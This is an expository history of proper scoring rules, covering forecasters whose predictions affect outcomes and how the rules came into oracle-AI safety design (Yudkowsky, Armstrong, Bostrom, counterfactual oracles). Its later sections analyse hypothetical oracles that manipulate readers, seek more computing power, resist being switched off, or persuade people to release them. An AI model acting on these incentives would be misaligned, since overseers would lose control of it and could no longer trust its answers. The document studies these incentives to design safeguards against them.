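Without the assumption that the curve has no jumps, an accurate forecast may not exist. Suppose drivers keep a road clear by avoiding it whenever the published chance of a jam is above 50%, and crowd onto it and jam it otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong. Bank runs can instead have more than one fixed point. A confident forecast of a run may cause one and a confident forecast of calm may prevent one, so either would be accurate and the forecaster decides which comes true. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that in a model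 of a whole economy under uncertainty, even one that is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

Even when a fixed point exists, the forecaster has to find it. The pollster needs to know how strongly voters react to his forecast, including how far they believe him. If the underdog effect is half as strong as he thinks, the correct figure is 58%, and his 56⅔% will be wrong. Palacio-Vera calls these requirements stringent and notes that forecasters may never learn the correct public prediction.

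Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon asked whether a correct announcement exists, which leaves open whether a forecaster paid by a scoring rule would choose to make it. Oesterheld and colleagues showed decades later that she often would not. Writers on scoring rules generally set the question aside, sometimes explicitly. In *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, a survey of ways to elicit beliefs in experiments, Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014) state that they assume the outcome is independent of the report. Gneiting and Raftery had left this assumption implicit in their notation.

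A forecaster can also influence an event by acting on it herself. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, worry that a market in forecasts of terrorism could reward terrorists, and that a company's internal market on whether a product will ship could reward sabotage. In these cases the payment gives the forecaster a reason to change the outcome, even if the forecast affects no one else.

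Some proper rules are safer than others. Suppose an employee says that a product has a 20% chance of shipping. Under the quadratic loss, she loses 0.64 if it ships and 0.04 if it does not, so she is better off by 0.60 if it does not ship. If she also receives a bonus of 1 for shipping, whatever she reported, she gains 0.36 if the product ships and loses 0.04 if it does not, so she wants it to ship. Like the bonus for rain in Brier's rule, this bonus leaves the rule proper, but it removes her reason to delay the product.

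Shi and colleagues work out which proper scoring rules never reward a forecaster for acting against the interests of the person who pays her. With n forecasters, this protection raises the worst-case payment to roughly n times what it would otherwise be, because each forecaster who could do harm needs her own incentive not to.

### Advice that prevents its own test

Savage's tenth section, which Sono quotes at length, describes an oil company that wants a geologist's opinion of a well. The company could offer to sell him shares in the well at various prices and infer his opinion from what he buys. Savage regarded this as another form of proper scoring rule, and it works if the company will drill regardless of what the geologist thinks. But if his opinion helps decide whether the company drills, some of the events it asked him about "may never be tested precisely because of his advice". Savage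 thought this seemed an insurmountable obstacle in many situations where people seek advice. For example, nobody finds out how an operation would have gone if the surgeon decides against it, or how a student would have done if the college rejects her.

He saw one possible way around it, which he credited to McCarthy's 1956 note. The company gives the geologist a small fraction of all its profits and losses, and agrees to use his probabilities in all its decisions. Suppose drilling costs $1 million and a successful well brings in $4 million, so the company should drill if the chance of oil is above 25%. A geologist with a 1% share who believes the chance is 40% expects to make $6,000 if the company drills, and nothing if he talks it out of drilling by saying 20%. If he believes 20% and says 40%, he expects to lose $2,000. When the company doesn't drill, his share is zero whether or not there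 was oil, so nobody needs to find out.

The geologist still has little reason to be precise, because the company drills the same well and he receives the same share whether he says 30% or 90%. Savage acknowledged that a share in a business may be only weakly proper, meaning that other reports may have the same expected payoff as the truth. The geologist has more reason to be exact if the company can also choose how deep to drill, because more of his possible reports then lead to different decisions. He also has to trust the managers to use his numbers. The remedy deliberately abandons the no-stakes condition, since it gives the expert the same stake in the decision as his employer.

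Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm's *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010) studies forecasts that guide decisions. In its model, a decision maker asks an expert how likely each action is to succeed, then chooses an action by a decision rule that the expert knows. The most natural rule is to choose the action with the highest reported chance of success. Chen and Kash's *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (2011) extends the work to other decision rules and to more than two outcomes. It opens with the example of a broadcaster with one slot to fill, who will never learn how many people would have watched the show that didn't air.

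The ordinary quadratic loss fails here, as it did for the expert who believed product A had a 50% chance of success and product B a 10% chance. She understated A's chance so that the company would launch B, whose outcome was more predictable. Othman and Sandholm's rule adds a bonus of 1 for success to the quadratic loss, so it pays the expert 2r − r² if the chosen action succeeds and −r² if it fails, where r is the probability of success she gave that action. An honest expert now expects 0.25 if the company launches A and only 0.01 if it launches B, so she has no reason to understate A's chance.

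She still has no incentive to tell the truth about B. The company launches A and pays her the same whether she puts B's chance at 10% or 40%. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can do better if the reports completely determine the choice. Chen and Kash call a rule quasi-strictly proper if it makes honesty uniquely best for any action the decision maker might take, but not for the others. That may be enough for a company that only wants to pick the better product, but not for one that also wants to know how much better it is.

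The company can get honest forecasts for both products by choosing between them partly at random. Suppose it launches the product with the higher forecast 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time, and divides the expert's quadratic loss by the probability of the launch it made. The forecast for the weaker product is then scored only 1% of the time, but its loss is multiplied by 100. On average both forecasts count in full, and the expert can't change this by changing which product has the higher forecast. She expects a loss of 0.34 (0.25 + 0.09) if she is honest about A and B, and 0.59 (0.50 + 0.09) if she says that A has no chance.

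Chen and Kash's general formula has the same division in it. If P is the table of the expert's probabilities for each outcome under each action, the payment when the decision maker takes action i and outcome o follows is

S(i, o, P) = G(P) − G′(P) : P + G′ᵢₒ(P) / Dᵢ(P)

where G is a convex function, G′ is its slope, the colon means multiplying matching entries and adding them up, and Dᵢ(P) is the probability of taking action i after seeing the report. Apart from Dᵢ(P), this is the curve and ruler of the ordinary theorem. If the report rules an action out altogether, Dᵢ(P) is zero and the division is impossible. Chen and Kash then require the slope in that direction to be zero, which means that the expert's expected payment cannot depend on what she says about that action.

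Chen and Kash proved that a strictly proper scoring rule exists whenever every action has some chance of being selected, whatever the expert reports. They proved the converse only in part, showing that no such rule exists if the expert can change her forecast for an action that has no chance of being selected while her other forecasts and every action's chance of selection stay the same. They left the remaining cases as an open problem.

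The decision maker must carry out the random choice, so one time in a hundred the company launches a product it expects to do worse. A hospital could hardly operate that way. The expert also faces losses up to a hundred times the usual size, and a risk-averse expert may distort her report to avoid them. Hudson later found, in *Joint Scoring Rules*, that scoring several experts against one another removes their incentive to influence the decision, so the decision maker doesn't have to make deliberately bad choices.

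### Experts with something to gain

Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler examined the no-stakes condition in a 1988 paper, *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, which Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999) later included in a book. They compared three ways of obtaining an expert's probability: scoring rules, payment in lottery chances, and promissory notes, which pay a fixed sum if the event happens and which the expert has to price. All three yield her true belief if her utility is linear in money. If it isn't, the lottery still works as long as she has no other stake in the event, but scoring rules and promissory notes also require very small payments. If her utility is nonlinear and she has another stake, all three can fail.

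Consider a farmer who believes that the chance of rain is 50%. Rain would ruin his harvest, so an extra dollar is worth twice as much to him if it rains. More generally, let his belief be p and let a dollar be worth w times as much in the rain. For small payments, he weighs what he would receive if it rains by pw and what he would receive if it stays dry by 1 − p. His best report is therefore the one that somebody without a stake would make if she believed

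pw / (pw + 1 − p)

which for this farmer is two thirds. Smaller payments do not help, because w depends on the harvest and not on the size of the fee.

Kadane and colleagues describe the results as particularly extreme when the expert belongs to a market in equilibrium. This seems to follow from the formula. Suppose the farmer can buy insurance that pays $1 if it rains, and he keeps buying until another policy is no longer worth its price. The price then equals the fraction above. If somebody now offers him a small payment under a proper scoring rule, his best report is the market price, whatever he believes about the rain.

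Savage had already worried that large payments, though they make experts think harder, also lead them to report numbers that partly reflect their attitude to money. He hoped for small or even "purely symbolic" payments on top of the usual fee. He also noted that an ideal subject would respond identically to every proper scoring rule, however small the payments, so any reason to prefer one rule to another must come from how real people fall short of the ideal. Estimating the probabilities of very rare events seemed to him close to hopeless. If an expert believes that a disaster has one chance in a million and reports zero, the quadratic rule adds only a trillionth of a unit to their expected loss. Payments big enough to make the expert care would be far too big for their utility to stay linear.

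When an expert has a stake in the decision, the decision maker can try to cancel it. Boutilier mentions a division head who might exaggerate demand for a product to win research money, and a member of a hiring committee who might misstate the odds that a candidate will take another job. A company that refused to listen to anyone with an interest would lose much of its best information. He proposes paying the expert an ordinary proper score minus whatever she gains from the decision that follows. Suppose a mayor uses a forecast to decide whether to rent a banquet hall owned by the forecaster's relative, and the booking is worth 0.05 to the forecaster. The mayor deducts 0.05 from the payment if she rents the hall, which leaves the forecaster with the proper score alone. Boutilier proved that every proper payment scheme for an expert with a known stake has this form. The expert doesn't need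 to know how the decision maker chooses, as long as the expert can check the decision afterwards.

However, the forecaster may prefer not to take part. If she expects the mayor to rent the hall anyway, she can avoid the deduction by keeping quiet. To be sure of getting a forecast, the mayor has to raise the payments until taking part is at least as good for her as any decision she could hope for by staying out. This costs little if their interests mostly agree, but a lot if they conflict. Boutilier therefore advises decision makers to consult experts whose interests match their own, or whose interests are small compared with what the decision is worth.

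The mayor also has to know what the booking is worth to the forecaster. Suppose the mayor deducts 0.05 when the true value is 0.06. The forecaster still gains 0.01 by getting the hall rented, but a lie of size d lowers her expected score by d² under the quadratic rule, so she will not lie by more than 0.1. She can therefore gain by lying only if her true belief is between 0.7 and the mayor's threshold of 0.8. Near the threshold, the options are worth nearly the same to the mayor, so these lies do her limited harm. Boutilier proved general bounds of this kind. He also showed that a decision maker can limit the harm by making the payments sensitive to small lies only near the thresholds.

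Television forecasters have an audience to please. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) checked rain forecasts from The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, at 42 places over 14 months. Its forecasts for the next few days were well calibrated between 40% and 90%, meaning that it rained about as often as they implied, but not below 30% or above 90%. Overall, the channel overstated the chance of rain, especially from April to September.

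More than 87 million American households received The Weather Channel, according to Bickel and Kim. A broadcaster might lean towards forecasting rain because viewers who get soaked after a dry forecast are likely to complain more than viewers who carry an umbrella for nothing, but it is unclear from the figures whether that motive or poor forecasting tools were responsible. Bickel, Floehr and Kim report in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* that the channel artificially avoids forecasts of 50%, which does look like a policy. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 50% but reports 60% adds 0.01 to her expected quadratic loss, so concern for the score would not lead her to do this.

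### Forecasters who think ahead

Savage saw a difficulty with sharing the business. A geologist who owns shares in the oil company has a reason to give honest probabilities, but he also wants to keep his job and win promotion, and for that he has to "appear worthy, as opposed to simply being worthy". Savage added that this complication affects every use of proper scoring rules with professional experts.

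Even a strictly proper score can fail to reward honesty when forecasters are competing for a promotion. Suppose two forecasters both believe that the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%, and their employer will promote whichever of them gets the better score. If one honestly reports 70%, the other can report 72% and win whenever it rains, which she expects to happen 70% of the time. If she also reported 70%, they would tie. Forecasters can have the same incentive to exaggerate when a client picks advisers by their records, and Savage himself suggested, as a rough rule, staying with the expert whose past opinions would have earned you the most.

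The economist Robin Hanson turned scoring rules into a market, and there the problem became a standard part of the theory. In his market scoring rule, the market always displays a current probability, and anyone may change it. A trader who moves it from a to b receives the score for b and pays the score for a once the outcome is known. Each trader in effect buys out the one before, so the sponsor pays only the difference between the last score and the first, however many people trade. Under the quadratic rule, a trader who believes p expects to earn

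(a − p)² − (b − p)²

She cannot change the first term, so she does best by moving the market to b = p.

This holds for a trader who trades once. If she can trade again later, she may want others to be wrong in the meantime so that she can earn more by correcting them. Chen and Kash describe work by Stanko Dimitrov and Rahul Sami on traders who mislead people in one market to profit in another. Suppose one market is on whether it will rain on Saturday, and another is on whether Saturday's match will be called off, which will happen if and only if it rains. Both markets start at 50%, and the match market pays twice as much. The first trader has good information and believes the chance of rain is 80%. The second has no information and will copy the rain market's figure into the match market.

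If the first trader honestly moves the rain market to 80%, she expects to earn 0.09. The second trader then moves the match market to 80%, which leaves her nothing to correct. If she instead moves the rain market to 20%, she expects to lose 0.27 there. But the second trader then moves the match market to 20%, and she can correct it to 80% for an expected gain of 0.72. Bluffing therefore earns her an expected 0.45 overall, five times what she would expect from trading honestly. Traders can also bluff within a single market and correct the price later, as Di, Dimitrov and He (2019) note.

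The second trader may learn not to trust her. Savage had described a similar problem between an expert and a client. A client who notices that his expert is too optimistic will discount the forecasts, but if the expert suspects this, they "may well be on the escalator to perdition". However, Boutilier cites a model by Hanson and Ryan Oprea in which attempts at manipulation make a market more accurate, because they give other people more reason to take part.

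Economists and computer scientists already called traders who don't plan ahead "myopic." Chen and Kash use the term when they want to ignore later trades, assuming that each trader behaves as though she were the last. This assumption makes the mathematics work, and nobody expected real traders to satisfy it.

In a market that guides a decision, even a myopic trader can expect to profit from misreporting her beliefs. Chen and Kash repeat an example of Othman and Sandholm's in which a company will take whichever of two actions has the higher market probability of success. The first is at 80% and the second at 30%. A trader agrees about the first but believes the second has a 75% chance. If she raises the second to 75%, the company still takes the first action, so her correction is never tested and she earns nothing. If she raises it to 81%, the company takes the second action. She then expects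 a profit because 81% is much closer than 30% to what she believes, even though she has led the company to choose the action she thinks is worse. Later traders who share her beliefs have no reason to correct the 81%.

Choosing the action partly at random does not reliably make traders honest in such a market. In another of Chen and Kash's examples, the company chooses each action with a probability proportional to its forecast, and uses a scoring rule that is strictly proper for a single expert. The market already shows the correct forecasts of 80% and 70%, but a myopic trader who agrees with both does best by changing them to 75% and 75%, which erases the difference the company wanted to know about. She does this because the amount she pays for the previous forecast depends on which action the company takes, so she can reduce it by changing the decision. The company could restore her incentive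 to be honest by paying her for her own forecast alone, but its costs would then rise with every trader it paid this way.

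## Oracle AI before it had a scoring rule, 2005–2014

Writers on AI safety knew about proper scoring rules years before anyone proposed using one to reward a machine. Many of them followed the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Singularity Institute, an American organisation that studied the risks of machines far smarter than people. In 2005 he published *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, a long essay on how to reason, in which he used a proper score to judge theories and beliefs. He argued that a good theory puts most of its probability on a few results, so it scores well if one of them happens and badly if none does.

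### A score for thinking

In the essay's main example, a light flashes red, blue or green, and a player divides a dollar of play money among the colours. An experimenter then pays the player real money according to her bet on the winning colour. Yudkowsky wants a proper payment rule, and first suggests paying a dollar minus the squared error of the winning bet.

This works for two colours but not for three, as a reader pointed out in *Question on math in "A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation"*. Suppose the chances are 50% for red, 20% for blue and 30% for green. Honest bets of 50, 20 and 30 cents earn 60 cents on average, but bets of 61, 3 and 36 cents earn slightly more than 61 cents. Brier's score avoids the problem by also counting the errors on the colours that did not win.

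Yudkowsky drops squared errors anyway, because he wants the total score to be the same whether two flashes count as two predictions or as one. If the player gives green 60% on the first flash and then, having seen green, gives blue 25% on the second, she has given green followed by blue 60% × 25%, or 15%. Only a logarithm turns that multiplication into addition. In bits, she scores about −0.74 for the first flash and −2 for the second, which add up to −2.74, the score for a single prediction of 15%. This is Good's rule, reached by a different argument, and Yudkowsky says that it "rewards honesty".

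Yudkowsky calls "proper scoring rule" a standard mathematical term, but his references do not include Brier, Good or Savage. They include the physicist E. T. Jaynes on probability theory and a 2002 work by Yates and colleagues on human judgment. A reader could therefore learn the theorem from this essay without learning about Savage's geologist or any of the other experts who had reasons to lie. Yudkowsky treats artificial intelligence in the essay as something to forecast, asking how confident someone should be that the Sun will rise tomorrow if an AI in a basement might take it apart first.

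The essay had a lasting influence. In *Toward a New Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, Abram Demski credits it and Yudkowsky's other writings with using the best technical understanding of practical reasoning then available. Demski later wrote about predictors that influence what they predict.

Yudkowsky did notice one way to cheat. He invents a religion, "Bayesianity", whose followers are judged after death by multiplying together the probabilities they gave to everything that happened to them. Someone who gives each sunrise 99.9% loses about half a bit a year even if the Sun always rises. He says nobody can game this system, then admits that a believer could by dying at age five. If the religion forbids suicide, she can still avoid every situation where she might be unsure of something.

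The joke points to a real problem with the logarithmic score, which is never above zero, so another question can never raise the total. Honesty is the best strategy for any given question under this rule, but someone who cares about her lifetime score also has a reason to control which questions she is asked.

### Why answering questions is a goal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was apparently the first to suggest oracle AI, according to Pablo's encyclopedia entry *Oracle AI*. Yudkowsky argued against the idea in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). In the comments below the post, he said he reconsidered it every year or so because Bostrom thought it might be important, asking himself how much safety it would provide.

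People who proposed an oracle to Yudkowsky usually said that it would need no goals, since it would only answer questions. He replied that a person who is asked the time and says "7:30" doesn't seem to be pursuing a goal either, but only because she takes for granted her watch, her ability to read it and her wish to answer. He argued that a machine that finds superhumanly good answers has to decide which information to collect, which methods to try and how to improve its own program. Something must steer those choices towards good answers, and in a very capable machine that steering would have to be powerful.

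He then asked what such a machine would do if its goal were slightly wrong. One possibility was a universe filled with tiny users who ask tiny, easy questions. An oracle whose total score rises with every good answer has an incentive to get as many easy questions as possible, while one that can only lose points has an incentive to get none. A scoring rule that is proper for each question separately does not remove either incentive.

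Yudkowsky also thought that designers could not simply order the oracle to affect the world only through its answers. A spinning hard drive exerts a tiny gravitational pull on objects outside the room, and small disturbances can grow into large ones. If any outside effect brought an infinite penalty, every option would be infinitely bad, so the penalty could not help the machine choose between them. He thought that making a safe oracle would require solving much the same problems as making an AI that could safely act on its own, though he did not say it was impossible.

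A commenter called Shane described a more passive machine that would take in data, update a huge probability distribution and stop. People would then look up the probabilities they wanted. He compared it to a file-compression program on an enormous computer. Yudkowsky answered that a machine able to predict the world well would have to run models of things in it, including dangerous AIs, and that one of these might escape or manipulate whoever examined the results.

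Another commenter imagined an oracle whose goal was to increase its total number of verified predictions. The commenter saw that such an oracle would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because the total would then stop growing. This was close to giving an oracle a score, but nobody in the discussion suggested scoring each answer separately.

### Predictors and tools

The idea came up repeatedly on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place. The 2011 post *Is it possible to build a safe oracle AI?* proposes a program that continues sequences. Its user could feed it the Singularity Institute's past publications, have it predict the future ones, and read the article that explains how to make AI safe. But printing that article today would change what the institute goes on to publish.

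Forum members soon argued that any sufficiently good predictor would include itself in its model of the world and have to allow for how people react to its answer. It might then, in effect, select self-fulfilling predictions. Others doubted this, because a program that only updates probabilities need not choose among predictions by their accuracy. One member noted that there might be several self-consistent answers or none, a point Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon had worked out for public forecasts more than half a century earlier.

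In February 2012 a forum member called jacobt posted *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal*, which did specify a reward. The user supplies a short program that scores any answer from 0 to 1, along with a penalty rate for computing steps. In one example, the machine must pick numbers that add up to zero from the list 4, 5, −3, −5, −6 and 9. It can choose 4, 5, −3 and −6, and the program checks the sum.

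Such a question automatically meets the no-influence and testability conditions, since the sum is the same whatever anyone does with the answer and the program can check it at once. But most questions people would like to ask an oracle don't meet them automatically. For example, no program can check today whether a new drug will be safe in ten years, so the oracle would have to give a probability, and jacobt's scheme has no rule for grading one.

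That May, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in a critique of the Singularity Institute that it had neglected the difference between an agent, which carries out plans, and a tool, which only displays them. Google Maps, for example, works out the fastest route and shows it to the driver, who can ignore it. A much more intelligent tool might calculate which action would do most to increase some quantity, then explain the action and its likely consequences to a person who would decide whether to take it.

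Yudkowsky replied in June that a driver knows what she wants from a route and can easily judge one, but that a plan to cure a disease might have far too many consequences for anyone to read through. To choose which consequences to report, the machine would need a model of what people care about. He regarded Karnofsky's tool as a kind of oracle that answers with plans, so he thought it would face the difficulties he had described in 2008.

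Karnofsky saw the basic part of such a machine as a calculation that ranks actions, and thought engineers could leave out the step that carries out the best one. Yudkowsky disagreed because he thought the ranking itself required a powerful search directed at some goal. Neither view settles how to check the tool's estimates for plans its user rejects, although Chen and Kash had published scoring rules for that situation a year earlier.

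### The missing measure of accuracy

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, all at Oxford, published the first long academic treatment of oracles, *Thinking inside the box*, in the journal *Minds and Machines* in 2012. They thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI, and much of their article covers ways to control one, either by limiting what it can do or by shaping its goals.

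They wanted an oracle that states probabilities. They also called accuracy an AI-complete problem, meaning that solving it is as hard as building a machine with human-level intelligence. The difficulty is clear when the oracle answers in ordinary language. Suppose someone asks how to end malaria, and the oracle describes a plan that would work but doesn't mention that it would poison the rivers. Every sentence might be true, so to mark the answer down, the designers would need a measure that accounts for what the questioner meant and what she would have wanted to know.

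Armstrong and his co-authors declined to specify how accuracy should be measured. This was reasonable for answers in essay form, because no one had a suitable measure, but statisticians had been proposing measures for probabilities since 1950. The choice matters because an oracle that is designed to optimize an improper measure, such as absolute loss, has an incentive to report probabilities it doesn't believe.

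The acknowledgments of *Thinking inside the box* include Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, the economist who had designed a market based on scoring rules. Either could have told the Oxford group about scoring rules, but the acknowledgments list no specific contribution from either. Hanson had also joined the discussion below *Dreams of Friendliness*, where he argued about whether people would share in the gains if AIs cooperated with one another. His acknowledgment shows that the Oxford group was in touch with an expert on scoring rules, but not that they discussed the subject with him.

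### Reset, discounting and indifference

The article has no scoring rule, but it discusses several precautions that address the conditions such a rule would need. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested one of them, resetting the oracle after each answer.

If the designers return the oracle to its original state after every answer, and it cares only about the current question, it has no reason to seek resources for later ones. Without the reset, it could benefit from giving a false forecast. Suppose the designers had chosen the quadratic loss, and the oracle expects to answer 100 questions. It believes the chance of an epidemic is 0.7, so saying 0.9 adds 0.04 to its expected loss on that question. But if the more alarming forecast persuades its owners to buy it more computers, and these lower its expected loss by 0.01 on each of the other 99 questions, the lie reduces its total expected loss by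 0.95.

The second half of that condition is essential because erasing a machine's memory does not by itself change its goal. If the goal is the best total score over all 100 questions, the machine may still help the fresh copies that will answer the other 99. A reset therefore works best with an oracle that already has the narrow concern that writers on AI later called myopia. It also has a drawback, since the oracle cannot learn from earlier questions or hold a conversation.

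The article also considers a very high discount rate, a less drastic way to shorten the oracle's outlook, but raises an objection to it. The arithmetic of the example gives one reason for doubt. Suppose each question counts half as much to the oracle as the one before. The extra computers are now worth only 0.01 in total, so the oracle will no longer report 0.9. But if the benefit is proportional to the size of the exaggeration, a smaller exaggeration still benefits the oracle, and its best report is 0.725. A higher discount rate brings that number closer to 0.7 but never all the way. It also makes the oracle give less weight to any later harm from its answer.

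The last of the three precautions is to make the oracle indifferent to whether anyone reads its answer. Armstrong had been developing a general method for this, called utility indifference. The designers adjust the machine's utility function so that the expected utility of any given action is the same whether or not a particular event happens.

Suppose an honest answer would be worth 0.8 to the oracle if nobody read it and 0.75 if somebody did. A manipulative answer would be worth 0.6 unread but 0.95 if read, because its reader would do something that made it come true. An oracle that expects a reader chooses the manipulative answer. The adjustment gives each answer its unread value even when somebody reads it, so the oracle chooses the honest answer, worth 0.8, over the manipulative one, worth 0.6.

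People may still react to the answer and change the outcome, so the no-influence condition can fail. If the oracle gives a bank a 5% chance of a run on the assumption that nobody will see the forecast, publishing the figure may make it wrong. But the oracle no longer has a reason to exploit people's reactions. The designers must also calculate the adjustment correctly, which requires knowing what the oracle would have expected if nobody had read its answer. With Armstrong's later erasure event, which grew out of this precaution, the answer occasionally does go unread.

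A LessWrong commenter had a similar idea in 2012. A predictor would contain a random number generator that occasionally made it reply "no predictions today". It would always predict what would happen if it gave that reply, so its forecasts would not depend on how people reacted to them. Another commenter answered that this would work less well as people came to depend on predictors. If governments and businesses relied on the predictor every day, it might keep forecasting an economic crash, because that is what would happen on a day without it.

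### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought oracles to a much wider audience. It compares them with genies, which carry out one command at a time, and sovereigns, which pursue broad aims on their own. It also discusses tools of the kind Karnofsky wanted. Bostrom thought ordinary software was a poor guide to how safe such tools would be. If people badly specify the solution they want, a powerful search process may find one that meets the specification but does something they never intended. The search might also come to include plans for getting more computing power.

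He looked for kinds of questions that would require less trust in an oracle. Some answers, such as mathematical proofs, are hard to find but easy to check, so even an untrustworthy oracle could be useful for these. People could also ask several oracles the same question and compare their answers, although agreement would be weak evidence if the oracles shared a reason to deceive. He warned that honest answers could also be dangerous, since an oracle might give whoever controlled it enormous power over everyone else.

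He also made some progress on the measure that the 2012 article had left open. An oracle that answers open questions needs some way to rank true answers by how informative or appropriate they are. If it accepts only yes-or-no questions, it doesn't need this ranking and can reply with a single bit, or with a few more to show its confidence. Those extra bits amount to a probability, so designers could grade them with Brier's or Good's rule if they later learned the correct answer.

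## The scoring rule enters oracle design, 2015–2018

In March 2016 Stuart Armstrong proposed an oracle whose reward combined a proper scoring rule with a small random chance that nobody would read the answer. The idea of an unread answer was older and grew out of his work on utility indifference. In *The germ of an idea*, a short forum post, he asked whether indifference could keep an AI from adapting to any countermeasure, not just keep an oracle from manipulating its readers. A commenter recalled that the forum member Wei Dai had suggested something similar two years earlier.

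Early in 2015 Armstrong spent two days alone on what he called an "AI control retreat", looking for ways around the usual objections to safety proposals. In *New(ish) AI control ideas*, his index of the posts that followed, he wrote that one theme they shared was that designers who want a machine to behave in some way should define the behaviour and program it, because it won't arise on its own.

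### Acting as though nobody will read it

*An Oracle standard trick*, from June 2015, applies this to oracles. Armstrong recommended that designers by default send an oracle's output through a random process that might destroy it, and set the oracle's goal so that the oracle acts as if it believed nobody would ever read the output.

The oracle can know that people will almost certainly read its answer and still choose the answer for the rare case in which they don't, so it doesn't need to have a false belief. Similarly, someone choosing a life jacket thinks only about what will happen if the boat sinks, even though she expects it to stay afloat.

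Some readers disliked this separation of belief from action and thought it would make the machine fragile. Armstrong replied that he had changed only what the oracle values, not how it makes decisions. He thought a machine that rewrote its own program was much more likely to preserve its values than to preserve an odd rule of reasoning. Others asked why an oracle that acted as if nobody was listening would answer at all. He replied that its original goal still gave it a reason to send messages.

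The post recommends a precaution for oracles in general, but it leaves that original goal unspecified and contains no formula for accuracy. Armstrong recognized that the precaution fails if accuracy depends on how readers react. For such cases, he suggested isolating the first reader and having the oracle act as if a nuclear bomb would go off before that person could talk to anyone else.

### The first reward with a proper rule in it

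The formula came in *True answers from AI*, the earliest known text to combine the erasure event with a proper rule. An oracle in a sealed box sends out one number, q, as its estimate of some quantity u between 0 and 1. A random event E, which Armstrong called erasure, occasionally destroys the message before anyone can see it. The oracle's reward is

I_E × (2qu − q²)

where I_E is 1 if the erasure event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If Q is the value of u that the oracle expects when nobody reads its message, its expected reward is

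P(E) × (2qQ − q²) = P(E) × [Q² − (q − Q)²]

The answer affects only the last term, which is zero at q = Q, so the oracle maximizes its expected reward by reporting what it expects. With a 1% chance of erasure and an expectation of 0.7, its expected reward is 0.0049 if it honestly reports 0.7 and 0.0045 if it reports 0.9. The difference is small, but an oracle that only maximizes expected reward will still report 0.7.

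A reader asked about self-fulfilling prophecies in a comment on a summary of the method, also titled *True answers from AI* and dated 10 March 2016. If a trusted oracle published its estimate of the chance of a nuclear war between Russia and the United States within six months, 0.001 and 0.8 might both prove accurate. The reply was that the erasure term deals with this, because the oracle acts as though nobody reads its predictions.

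Armstrong's formula is a scoring rule, though he did not call it one. When u is 1 or 0, it is the quadratic score that the convex construction gives for the curve q². This equals Brier's loss with the sign reversed, plus 1 if the event happens. He mentioned that a logarithmic formula might be more usual. When a commenter asked why he didn't use ordinary squared error, he first argued that it would not work, then agreed that it did, but only "by coincidence". Someone who had started from the forecasting literature would probably not have called this a coincidence, so he seems to have reached the rule by asking what utility function would make an AI print its expectation.

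Armstrong's defence of the bonus was better than his objection to squared error. Suppose that u is the share of a hospital's patients who recover, and the oracle assigns equal probability to 50% and 90%. It reports 0.7, and its expected squared error is 0.04. Now suppose it could ensure, by some means other than its answer, that only 20% recover. Its squared error would fall to zero, so an oracle rewarded only for accuracy would prefer this outcome. Under Armstrong's formula, its expected reward before multiplying by P(E) would fall from 0.49 to 0.04, so it would not interfere.

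But the bonus helps only if people want u to be high. If u is 1 when there is a nuclear war, the same formula gives the oracle an incentive to make war more likely.

Armstrong also wanted the oracle to search for things. In one version, a random process prints a string of bits, which could stand for a plan. The oracle names a string and estimates how well things would go if the process printed it. The oracle receives a reward only if the process prints that string and the erasure event happens. Chen and Kash had similarly used random choices to test forecasts about rejected actions.

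The difficulty is that a good plan may seldom come up. Suppose a lottery picks plan A half the time and plan B a tenth of the time, and the oracle thinks that A would succeed with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.9. Leaving out the chance of erasure, its expected reward is 0.5 × 0.6², or 0.18, for naming A and 0.1 × 0.9², or 0.081, for naming B. It therefore names the worse plan. Armstrong replaced the quadratic formula with

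r q^(r−1) u − (r − 1) q^r

where r is a number that the designers choose. The honest estimate is still best, and now earns q^r on average. With r = 5 the expected rewards are about 0.039 for A and 0.059 for B, so the oracle names the better plan. A large enough r always works, but nobody can know in advance how large it has to be. Without naming it, Armstrong was again using the convex construction, this time with the curve q^r.

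He also pointed out a problem with very low probabilities. If the string has 20 bits and all strings are equally likely, each comes up about once in a million runs. With a 1% chance of erasure, the oracle's estimate for any one string affects its reward about once in 100 million runs.

### How the counterfactual oracle works

Armstrong posted the first draft of an academic paper in July 2016 as *Three Oracle designs* (Armstrong 2016). In May 2017 he set out the convex construction in general form, and the paper followed in November. The June 2018 version, written with O'Rourke, presents two designs, the counterfactual oracle and the low-bandwidth oracle, and cites Gneiting and Raftery for the definition of a proper scoring rule. The formula had therefore been in use for some time before it appeared alongside Gneiting and Raftery's theorem.

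Armstrong and O'Rourke first worry that an oracle might prefer escaping to answering honestly. Suppose an honest answer earns it at most 1, but escaping would let it take control of its reward system and give itself 1,000. If a persuasive message has even a 1% chance of getting its readers to release the oracle, sending it has an expected reward of 10, ten times that of the best honest answer. Making the scoring rule proper doesn't help, because the gain from escaping doesn't depend on the score.

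In the counterfactual design, people ask for the value of some quantity F that a machine will be able to measure later, such as next month's rainfall. The oracle commits itself to an answer, o. Only then does a random device decide what happens to the answer. Usually people read it, and the oracle's reward is zero whatever they do next. Occasionally the erasure event E happens. Nobody reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for F and computes the score. In symbols, the reward is

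R = I_E · S(F, o)

where S is a proper scoring rule. A message that talks people into opening the box can work only when they read it, and in that case it earns nothing.

To find the oracle's best answer, take S to be minus the squared error, −(F − o)². The expected reward is P(E) times the expected score given erasure. The oracle can't change P(E), so it wants to make the expected squared error as small as possible. Write m for the expectation of F given E. Then

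E[(F − o)² | E] = (o − m)² + Var(F | E)

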